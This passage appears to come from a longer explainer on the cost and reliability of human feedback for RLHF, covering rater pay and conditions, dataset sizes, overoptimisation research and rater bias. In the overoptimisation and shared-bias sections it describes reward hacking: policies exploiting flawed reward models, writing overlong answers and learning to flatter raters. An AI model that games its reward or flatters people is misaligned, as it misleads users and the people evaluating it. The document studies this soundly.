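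Human feedback costs money to check as well as to collect. About 200 contractors in the United States annotated data for *HelpSteer*. At least two people at Scale AI reviewed each annotation, in addition to automated checks. Nvidia then ran its own checks and kept 37,120 samples.

At $20 an hour, $500,000 would pay for 25,000 hours of work, or about 100 people working full time for six weeks. At $100 an hour, it would pay for about 20 people over the same period. In practice the money buys less, because the vendor takes a share and the buyer discards some of the data.

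Lambert considers buying example answers for supervised fine-tuning less urgent. Developers train a base model on them, so the examples do not have to match what the current model writes.

### Why so little of the data is public

Data collection is one of the most secretive parts of post-training. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model (one whose parameters anyone can download) has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In his course slides for *Lecture 8*, he says instead that very few have, and names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples.

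*HelpSteer3-Preference* names its vendors as Scale AI, for general, scientific and programming questions, and a company called Translated, for other languages. It also prints the guidelines for raters. The ethics statement in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) says that Scale AI sets pay according to the project, the skills required and the local cost of living, but it gives no amounts.

One reason for the shortage is that vendors' standard terms often forbid buyers to publish the data they buy. Developers also keep their instructions to raters private. OpenAI published the full instructions for InstructGPT's raters in 2022 but later deleted them. Lambert recovered a copy and put it back online.

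Without the instructions and the judgements, outsiders cannot check whether a model's behaviour matches what its developer asked raters to reward. Secrecy also affects who uses human feedback. According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF use AI judges or ready-made reward models instead of human data, because collecting it from scratch is so much work.

### From general raters to specialists

The vendors' business has changed since ChatGPT. For *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. He writes that ChatGPT learned its manner from thousands of people who wrote and graded answers. By early 2025, people in the industry worried that this grading made models sound clever without making them reliable, except in programming, where answers could be checked automatically. AI companies therefore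 began paying professionals in other fields to write down exactly what good work looks like.

The result is a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer. Producing a rubric can take several people. One person writes a task and its rubric, another writes an ideal answer, and a third may explain every step that led to it, in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud. Others review the rubrics or use them to grade a model. On one of Mercor's projects, each task took several hours, compared with the few seconds that Christiano's contractors needed to choose between two clips.

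Some projects also build the setting for the tasks. Mercor has put together teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants to act out a company's work and write a hundred or more documents for it. One such company was a fictional mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team then used the documents to devise tasks that a model would fail.

*This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a February 2026 CNN report by Gold, describes the work of Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She tests models with cases from her own practice, wording some questions as a worried parent might and others in the language of a hospital form. When an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she writes what it should have contained. She and other specialists agree on a rubric before grading, and a later stage of training turns those grades into rewards. Brendan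 Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Gold that software engineers were the most sought-after experts, followed by people in finance, medicine and law.

Expertise helps less on questions of taste. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. But people disagree about what is funny, and Foody concluded that the company needed experts who knew how humour varied from place to place.

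Experts can also run out of useful things to teach. Dzieza spoke to a linguist who used to write three or four rubrics a week, each for a task the model could not do. By late 2025 the models could find the right papers on almost any obscure theory or language, and he struggled to finish even one rubric a week. The project soon ended. If his case is typical, each new expert task will take more hours as models improve, and so will cost more even if hourly pay stays the same.

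General raters still do some of the work. Experts make up only 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which relayed a Bloomberg report in October 2026.

### What the work pays

Hourly rates vary widely. The table also draws on Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* (January 2026) and Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). The Infobae article reports on a November 2026 essay by Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who has spent six years interviewing data workers. Scale AI owns the platform Outlier.

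| Work | Hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights lawyer | Up to $400 | PYMNTS, October 2026 |
| Dermatologist, Mercor | Up to $250 | Mint, January 2026 |
| Doctor in the United States, Outlier | Up to $180 | Infobae, November 2026 |
| Specialist in condensed matter physics | $170 | PYMNTS, October 2026 |
| Poet, Mercor | Up to $150 | Mint, January 2026 |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | PYMNTS, October 2026 |
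| Tagging Instagram videos, Mercor | $21, later $16 | Dzieza, March 2026 |
| Work in Swahili in Tanzania, Outlier | Up to $12.50 | Infobae, November 2026 |
| Work in Tagalog in the Philippines, Outlier | Up to $7.50 | Infobae, November 2026 |

Most of these are the highest rates advertised, and they don't show how many hours of work a person gets. Cook, in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, describes the doctors and the Tagalog speakers as doing the same work. They may use similar screens, but one listing requires a medical qualification and the other requires knowledge of Tagalog, so location alone does not explain the difference in pay.

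Mercor's payments suggest that the top rates are not typical. In August 2026 the company said it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. That averages about $133 per person per day, which is less than the advertised rate for one hour of a doctor's work. Many contractors must therefore earn much less than that rate, or work very little on an average day.

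Those payments have grown quickly. In February, Foody told CNN that Mercor was paying out more than $1 million a day and that its annualised revenue had passed $500 million. By June, annualised revenue was roughly $2 billion, according to an October 2026 report by Bianet, a Turkish news site. Payments of $4 million a day come to about $1.5 billion a year, which suggests that roughly three quarters of what customers pay Mercor goes to contractors, though the revenue and payment figures are two months apart.

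Investors expect the demand to last. They valued Mercor at about $10 billion in October 2025 and at $20 billion in November 2026, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) puts Surge AI's 2025 valuation at $25 billion. Gold quotes an analyst at the data firm PitchBook who thought the whole industry was worth at least $17 billion in February 2026, but does not say whether this means yearly spending. Dzieza reports that about half a dozen AI companies award the large contracts, each worth tens of millions of dollars, at least 20 times as much as Lambert's example.

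With so few large buyers, a vendor can lose business quickly. After Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI in 2025, Scale lost customers and laid off hundreds of employees, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*. Scale's interim chief executive, however, attributed the layoffs to changes in demand. Meta's competitors may have left because a vendor knows what its customers' models are bad at.

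### Why the work stops and starts

Raters go days or weeks without income between batches. Dzieza gives the example of a developer that finds its model weak in chemistry. The vendor recruits chemists, who work until there is enough data for a batch, then stop while the developer tests the effect. The developer may then send new instructions that make each task slower. The work no longer fits the vendor's cost estimate, so the vendor cuts pay or shortens the time allowed. The developer may instead decide that it needs only organic chemists, or that it has enough data. A senior employee at one data company told Dzieza that vendors promise workers nothing, partly because customers tell the vendors so little.

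Cancellations can affect thousands of people at once. *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting from November 2025, describes the end of a Mercor project for Meta that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. Contractors had recently heard that it would run until the end of the year. Mercor called the information "inaccurate" but would not say which part. Dzieza's sources say that Mercor then invited the contractors to do the same job under another name, for $16 an hour instead of $21. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California, where some of them lived.

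In *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), extracted in Longreads, a screenwriter named Fowler describes how companies hired and dismissed her on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible. Its spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that the work was project-based and could pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job.

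Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that, as a project went on, they had to do more in less time for lower pay. Bianet describes a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time for each task while the number of workers tripled. She earned nothing for tasks that ran over the time limit. She had been working 20 hours a week, but in her last two weeks she found only three hours of paid work, and she wasn't paid for time spent waiting for tasks. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, also describes lower pay for overtime.

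Mercor's contractors have to install software that tracks their time. One of them told Dzieza that it recorded everything he did on his computer and, if he stopped typing for a few minutes, prompted him to say whether he was working. Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. The company told Mint that the software makes sure people are working during the hours they bill and are not using AI to do the job.

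These interviews show that the practices exist but not how common they are, because people with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Some contractors do well. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month and several people who had liked their first projects.

### Older practices and new lawsuits

Some of these conditions go back to the years when data work mostly meant labelling images for low pay. Posada interviewed a former computing teacher in Venezuela who made just over $2 on his first day on Hive and Remotasks, two labelling platforms. Scale AI owned Remotasks, which closed in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. Scale AI attributed the closures to stricter security and said it had given three weeks' notice. It later admitted that its Kenyan workers had never received the notice because of operational errors.

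Posada found that Remotasks' terms from 2021 and Outlier's current ones share the same wording, which allows the platform to close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason. Outlier can also hold back pay while it investigates a task. In the ethics statement of *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Scale AI says it has specialists who review pay disputes and a hotline for anonymous complaints. A doctor on Outlier earns far more than the teacher did, but has hardly any more control over the terms.

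American courts are considering whether the vendors misclassify employees as independent contractors. Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, while denying that they had broken the law. Bianet reports that the claims also covered psychological harm to workers who had to evaluate disturbing material. Up to about $4.2 million of the settlement would go to lawyers. Infobae reports that the judge had not given final approval by 17 November 2026. Mercor is being sued in Texas for allegedly setting contractors' rates, controlling their hours and watching their screens while denying them employee status.

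### Do the conditions affect the data?

Nobody in these accounts measured whether the data got worse when time or pay fell. A vendor could find out by giving the same tasks to two groups with different time limits and asking independent experts to grade the results.

A retail specialist working for Mercor had to write tasks that a chatbot would fail. Her time limit fell from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. She told Dzieza that she turned off the tracking software, asked two chatbots for a question they could not answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. This is one person's account, but Mercor confirmed to Mint that it had caught some contractors using AI, and employees of data companies described a constant struggle to keep AI-written work out. When such work gets through, the developer pays expert rates for AI output and trains on it as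 if it were human judgement.

Time limits can also distort a vendor's own records. One Mercor contractor said he switched off the tracker to read instructions and kept working unpaid whenever he passed the target time. His recorded time therefore met the target. If enough people do this, the vendor has no sign that its limits are too short, and may base its next estimate on hours that omit part of the work.

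## How much feedback is needed, and how fresh must it be?

Published projects have trained models on anything from a few thousand human judgements to more than a million. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2, then OpenAI's main language model, to continue stories in a given style and to summarise texts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) covered only summarisation, mostly of Reddit posts. *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's chat model of that name. The table also includes the Atari experiments and InstructGPT.

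| Project | Task | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Playing one Atari game | 5,500 comparisons |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Continuing a story in a given style | 5,000 choices of the best of four |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Summarising | 60,000 choices of the best of four |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summarising | 64,832 comparisons |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Customers' requests | Rankings for 33,207 prompts |
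| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Helpful and safe chat | Over 1 million comparisons |

All of these figures date from 2023 or earlier, and their units differ. Each InstructGPT ranking contains several comparisons, for a total of between 200,000 and 1.2 million. Meta started with another 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

### What do more comparisons add?

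For a simple task, a few thousand judgements can be enough. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to reward happy continuations of a story in one experiment and vivid description in another. Raters preferred text from a model trained on 5,000 judgements to the original model's text 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for vividness. They preferred text from a model trained on 20,000 judgements to text from the one trained on 5,000 only 52% and 53% of the time, respectively.

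Their results for summaries were less clear. A model trained on 60,000 judgements beat one trained on 15,000 on 79% of Reddit posts but only 47% of news articles. The 60,000-judgement model also lost to one trained on 30,000 on the Reddit posts. Results vary between training runs, and repeating each run with human raters is expensive, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often a reward model predicted the raters' choices, which is a steadier measure. Increasing the training data from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, or about 1.1 points per doubling. Doubling the size of the reward model added 1.8 points. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) also found, in the Anthropic study *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that accuracy rose roughly with the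 logarithm of the number of comparisons.

A reward model's accuracy at predicting raters' preferences is limited to well below 100%, because raters disagree with one another. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on all their data was already approaching the accuracy of a single person. But a few points of accuracy can matter more than they seem to, because training against a reward model favours the answers it overrates.

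### How overoptimisation sets in

Measuring overoptimisation with people is expensive, because raters have to judge a large sample of answers at every stage of training to show whether quality is still rising. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

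They optimised the policy in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes which answers come out without changing the policy's parameters. The KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones is log n − (n − 1)/n.

Under both methods the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

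best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

PPO: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets how fast true quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. The table uses the best-of-n formula with the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
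| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 100. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Training once on four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same data made no difference.

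Adding a KL penalty did not make up for a shortage of data. In these experiments it had the same effect as stopping training earlier, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The researchers warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

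Overoptimisation also happens with real raters, who are less consistent than a gold reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarising policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Quality improved at first and then declined, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

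Bai and colleagues tested for the problem by splitting their human comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and optimising a policy against only one of the models. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent progress came from quirks in that model's half of the data.

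### Two kinds of error

Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways in which a proxy can mislead, and two of them matter most here. The simpler one is random error. If a proxy's score is true quality plus noise, the answers with the highest scores tend to be good answers whose scores were also raised by noise. Suppose the noise has a third of the variance of true quality, and both follow a bell curve. Answers that score 4 points above the mean are then only 3 points better than the mean, on average. A quarter of the apparent gain isn't real, but this kind of noise cannot make quality fall, because a higher score still means a better answer on average.

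The fall needs another explanation, and the researchers mainly attribute it to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons that raters saw, the proxy would learn to reward length. The policy's answers could then grow past the point where extra length helps, and the proxy would have no comparisons of answers that long to correct it. OpenAI's researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

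More comparisons of the same kind of answer reduce the first error. Reducing the second requires comparisons of the answers the policy has started to write.

### A formula for the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The improvement that post-training can achieve grows roughly in proportion to

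√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest that the policy may move from its starting point. Only the smaller of the two quantities counts. If K is smaller, extra comparisons are wasted because the policy cannot move far enough to use them. If log M is smaller, further optimisation has nothing left to learn from.

The theory behind the formula reduces post-training to choosing from a large stock of possible responses. Each response has a true score, drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ (which has nothing to do with the logistic function that shares the symbol). A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. Raters compare M pairs, which someone has picked in advance without knowing any of the scores. The policy then sees the results and chooses a suitable response. On average, its score can exceed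 that of an uninformed choice by at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the limit on data, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about responses that raters did not compare, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy therefore cannot beat an imaginary judge who knows the true score of every suitable response that raters compared and picks the best.

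The remaining step is to bound Z, the amount by which the best of N draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean, or zero if every draw is below the mean. For any positive number t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × excess) over the draws, because the best draw is one term of that sum. Each term averages exp(t²σ²/2), so the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average of Z is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest when t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ, which gives the bound.

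For the KL limit, a standard inequality bounds how much a change of distribution can raise an average when the KL divergence is at most K. The bound is K/t + tσ²/2, the same expression as before with K in place of the logarithm, and minimizing it over t again gives σ√(2K).

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this bound. Their method compares every pair among about √(2M) responses once, which takes at most M comparisons and reveals their complete order. From the responses that suit the prompt, it then draws a random group of about e^K and chooses the highest-ranked. Choosing the best of s responses produces a KL divergence of at most log s, so the policy stays within the KL budget. When M and K are large, the gain is at least the upper bound divided by about √2. The result also holds for raters who choose inconsistently, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Each response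 then gets a score equal to the share of comparisons it won, and the errors average out as the number of comparisons grows.

The table shows the upper bound when every response suits every prompt (p = 1) and the KL budget is large enough not to limit the bound. The last column gives log(1 + 2M), the KL budget above which the bound stops rising.

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain | KL divergence at which data becomes the limit |
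|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.9σ | 12.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4σ | 14.5 |

Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises the bound by only 38%, although a developer would have to pay for a thousand times as many judgements. The permitted KL divergence from the starting model should grow just as slowly, less than doubling over the same range.

### Does the formula fit?

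To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They took 1,000 prompts from users of LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots, and had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 responses to each, forming 300 pairs. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the resulting comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, choosing from up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest gold score for any value of n.

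A curve based on √log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the gold model's labels had no noise, and 95% to 96% with random Bradley–Terry choices, which changed about a third of the labels. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, applied to the same stock of responses. Curves in which the gain grew in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse.

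The evidence for the square root is weaker. Plain log M fitted equally well for the smallest proxy, but √log M fitted better for the larger ones, and the difference was statistically significant. If the two curves are matched at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ between those points by more than about 4% of the total rise. The practical implication is nearly the same either way, because each tenfold increase in data adds a constant amount with log M and slightly less each time with √log M.

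The most important limitation is that a model replaced the human raters throughout. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with people and with trained policies to future work. Their gold model also has a single consistent set of preferences, so the experiment shows how quickly a proxy can learn that one set, which may be easier than learning from hundreds of people who disagree.

The theory also idealises responses by treating their scores as independent, so learning that one answer is good gives the policy no information about similar answers. Real reward models depend on inference from one answer to another, and this produced the whole gain in the experiment, since the test prompts were new. The theory represents this inference only through p. The gold scores of real responses also did not quite follow a bell curve. In all four prompts that the researchers examined, the low scores were more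 spread out than the high ones. The researchers estimated the fitted curve's height and slope from the data, so the good fits are evidence for its shape but do not confirm values such as 3.9σ.

The number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, from two prompts in the smallest dataset, which had 600 comparisons, to 1,000 prompts in the largest. A developer who collected 300,000 comparisons on two prompts would probably see much less benefit, so the curve partly measures the effect of variety in the prompts.

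### Why old comparisons lose value

Every comparison in this experiment was equally fresh because one fixed model generated the responses for both training and testing. The proxies were therefore never tested on responses from a policy that had changed.

In ordinary RLHF, the policy does change. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model learns from the starting model's answers, most of which deserve low scores, and so becomes less reliable at the high end of the scale. After some training, the policy's answers fall in that range. Even thousands of human choices between poor and mediocre answers contain little information about how to choose between good and excellent ones.

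Stiennon and colleagues saw something similar with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that scores a summary by the words it shares with a human-written one. ROUGE agreed with raters on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models that had only learned to imitate examples. For summaries from the model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance. Their reward models still agreed with raters on 62% of comparisons between those summaries.

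The remedy is on-policy data, meaning judgements of answers from the model being trained or a close predecessor. Collecting it requires new human judgements, unlike most of the online training described earlier.

Ziegler and colleagues tested the difference directly. In one version, raters judged only the starting model's text. In the other, they kept judging the current policy's text during training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. With 60,000 judgements in each case, the version with fresh judgements won on 65% of news articles. On Reddit posts it won 64% of the time according to the paper's results table, or 71% according to its text. In the two style tasks fresh judgements made no difference, perhaps because those tasks needed little data.

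This result needs some caution because the raters favoured copied text. The model trained on fresh judgements copied whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. Training on fresh judgements may have done more to please these particular raters than to improve the summaries.

### Repeated rounds of collection

Companies building chat models adopted repeated collection early. Bai and colleagues gathered data in three stages. Raters first judged answers from the initial models, then answers that an early reward model had selected as the best of several, and finally answers from models trained with RLHF. In the last stage, the team retrained the reward model and the policy about once a week and had raters talk to the new version. Raters clearly preferred the resulting models. The later data also contained more high-quality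 answers, which were scarce in the first stage. Because more rounds also mean more data, the researchers also ran experiments with dataset size held fixed, which they cite as evidence that repeated collection itself helped.

Meta did the same with Llama 2, collecting new comparisons on the latest version before each round of training. Its researchers warn that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without examples of the new model's answers. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) points out that neither company released everything outsiders would need to reproduce its results.

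Old comparisons still have some use, because a reward model has to give bad answers low scores even if the policy no longer produces many of them. Meta kept its 1.5 million public comparisons in the training mix throughout, and Stiennon and colleagues retrained on all the data they had collected so far.

The formula that Gao and colleagues found for PPO gives a rough idea of how much repeated rounds could help. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is higher by b × d × log k than in a single step. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.69 × b × d, so each additional round adds less than the one before. The constant b mainly reflects unfamiliar answers. Fresh data does not reduce the losses from random error, which the researchers associate with a. They derived this result by assuming that a and b stay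 the same in every round and that the distances add up, and they did not test it.

Very frequent rounds also cause practical problems. Ziegler and colleagues collected judgements continuously while the policy trained, and a bug in any part of the system stopped everything. By the time they identified a careless rater, they had already trained the reward model on some of that person's judgements. They concluded that it would be better to collect a batch of judgements, train on it, and then collect more on the new policy. Stiennon and colleagues followed this advice and kept in close contact with their raters between batches.

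### Choosing what to ask

A developer can also try to get more from each judgement through active selection, which means carefully choosing what to show raters. Many comparisons are nearly useless because the reward model can already predict the answer, so raters' time is better spent on those it can't predict.

One option is to be selective about prompts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes many ways to do this, but most save computation rather than human work. Several estimate how often the model solves each problem and skip those it always or never solves, since a method such as GRPO learns nothing from them. This works for mathematics, where a program checks the answers, but it doesn't show that a developer could get the same reward model from fewer human comparisons by choosing better prompts.

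The evidence is stronger for choosing which answers to compare. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. Their algorithm updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers and the algorithm picks two to compare. Instead of a single last layer, the reward model has several small networks that each produce a score. Differences between these scores indicate the reward model's uncertainty, which the algorithm uses to guide its choice.

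This algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a conventional one that used 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers. Earlier work on active selection had reported twofold to fivefold savings on a narrower range of prompts.

Choosing better pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The algorithm also uses fresh answers throughout and fixes a problem that had made earlier online methods collapse after a certain amount of training. Normally the training signal is positive for an answer that the reward model predicts will win a comparison and negative for one it predicts will lose. The researchers prevented the collapse by adding a small positive amount to every signal. They also tried updating the policy without a reward model, as DPO does, but could not make this competitive.

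Asghari and colleagues project that the advantage will grow, so that their method with 1 million comparisons would match the conventional one with 1 billion. This extrapolates to 5,000 times the largest dataset they used. If gains grow as slowly as Aouad and colleagues suggest, the thousandfold difference in labels would also correspond to only a modest difference in quality. With p = 1 and no KL limit, their bound rises by only 21% between 1 million and 1 billion comparisons.

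The raters in this study were simulated as well. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made the choices according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and the same model judged the final results. The researchers argue that it is a reasonable stand-in for people because its preferences are more complex than the much smaller Gemma model could represent. Unlike people, though, it never gets tired or misreads an instruction, and it replies immediately. The algorithm updates more than 300 times to learn from 20,000 comparisons in groups of 64, while a six-week contract with weekly deliveries would allow six updates.

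## How reliable are the judgements?

Human raters disagree on roughly a quarter of comparisons. How much this harms the model depends on the cause. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons, but a bias most raters share does not. Some raters also have no real preference to report.

### How often do people agree?

The table gives agreement rates from three early projects. Someone who chose at random would agree with anybody 50% of the time.

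| Project | Who judged the same pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Two raters | 72% |
| Same project | A rater and a researcher | 73% |
| Same project, summaries from one model only | A rater and a researcher | 77% |
| Same project, summaries from one model only | Two researchers | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two raters who supplied training data | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two raters from the separate test group | 77% |
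| Anthropic's chat models, 2022 | A rater and a researcher | About 63% |

Agreement between raters shows how consistent they are, while agreement with researchers shows whether they apply the standard the developer intended. Raters can agree with each other but not with the researchers. In OpenAI's earlier GPT-2 project, for example, the raters liked the copied summaries, but the researchers thought many of them were poor.

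The rates also depend on which pairs people see, so they are a weak basis for ranking the projects. Stiennon and colleagues found that their best raters agreed with researchers about 85% of the time when comparing a model's summary with a human-written one. Agreement fell to about 65% when their weakest raters compared two summaries from the same trained policy. This is a problem for developers, because the fresh data they most need are comparisons of pairs from the current policy.

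Carelessness cannot explain most of the disagreement. The researchers had defined the task themselves, yet they agreed with one another only 73% of the time (±4 points). After they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Their choices did not necessarily become more accurate, since one person may have persuaded the other.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose every pair has a better answer, and each rater picks it with probability p, independently of other raters. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

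agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If agreement is 73%, then p = (1 + √0.46)/2, so each rater is right about 84% of the time. The equation also has a second solution, 16%, which would mean that raters are usually wrong, and the agreement rate alone cannot rule this out.

By the same reasoning, if the researchers were right 84% of the time and Anthropic's raters agreed with them 63% of the time, the raters were right roughly 69% of the time. Anthropic had chosen its raters for the quality of their writing rather than their agreement with researchers, hoping that varied data would make up for less checking.

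These calculations assume that one answer really is better. If 84% of people sincerely prefer answer A and 16% prefer B, two people picked at random will also agree 73% of the time, even though nobody has made a mistake.

If raters make errors independently, taking a majority vote reduces them. With three raters who are each right 75% of the time, all three are right 42% of the time and exactly two are right another 42%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. With five such raters, the majority is right 90% of the time.

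Stiennon and colleagues tried this on comparisons that several people had judged. Taking the most common choice of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If errors were independent and all pairs were equally difficult, the expected figure would be about 78%. The improvement suggests that people lean one way on many of the pairs they disagree about. If instead 44% of pairs were obvious and choices on the rest were random, a single rater would still agree with researchers 72% of the time, but combining three raters' choices would not increase agreement. This is only a rough check, as a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

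Despite this result, the team usually collected one judgement per comparison. Three judgements can cover three pairs instead of one, and a reward model trained on many pairs averages out random errors. Anthropic's data fits this explanation. On about 320 comparisons, its largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, although it was trained on raters' choices.

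### Errors that raters share

Adding more raters and taking a majority vote makes judgements less reliable when raters tend to make the same mistake. Suppose the shorter of two answers is better, but length impresses people, so each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the longer one. A single rater is right 40% of the time, a majority of three 35%, a majority of five 32%, and a majority of 101 only about 2%.

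A stronger bias can even make the data look reliable. Suppose the shorter answer is better but each rater chooses the longer one 84% of the time. Two raters then agree 73% of the time, the same rate as InstructGPT's raters, while each is right only 16% of the time. Collecting more comparisons trains the reward model to score longer answers higher, with growing confidence. A shared liking for flattery has the same effect, and the language model can then learn to flatter.

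Length influenced the raters who compared summaries. They preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' larger model to human-written ones about 70% of the time, or about 65% after adjusting for length. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over one trained only to imitate examples. Not all of this was bias, because a longer summary can include more of the original post. The 48-token limit on summaries also restricted how much the model could gain from length, but chat answers can be much longer.

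A confident tone can mislead raters who do not check facts. Anthropic told its raters that lying is unhelpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies containing broken web addresses. Its researchers wrote a test in which a user asks how American presidential elections work. One reply admits to not knowing, and the other gives a detailed explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the wrong explanation much higher. It had been trained only on answers written by models, so the unfamiliar text may partly explain the score.

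Bias from the order of the answers is easier to deal with than bias from their length, formatting or tone. If raters tend to favour whichever answer appears first, a developer can shuffle the order, so that the bias helps each answer equally often and becomes random error. Length, formatting and tone are part of the answers themselves, so a developer has to compare answers that are similar in that respect, or estimate the effect and subtract it.

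### Raters with no opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same survey question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. They seemed to be answering without a settled view. Social scientists call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that human feedback also contains non-attitudes, and that developers should look for them before deciding how to combine raters' judgements.

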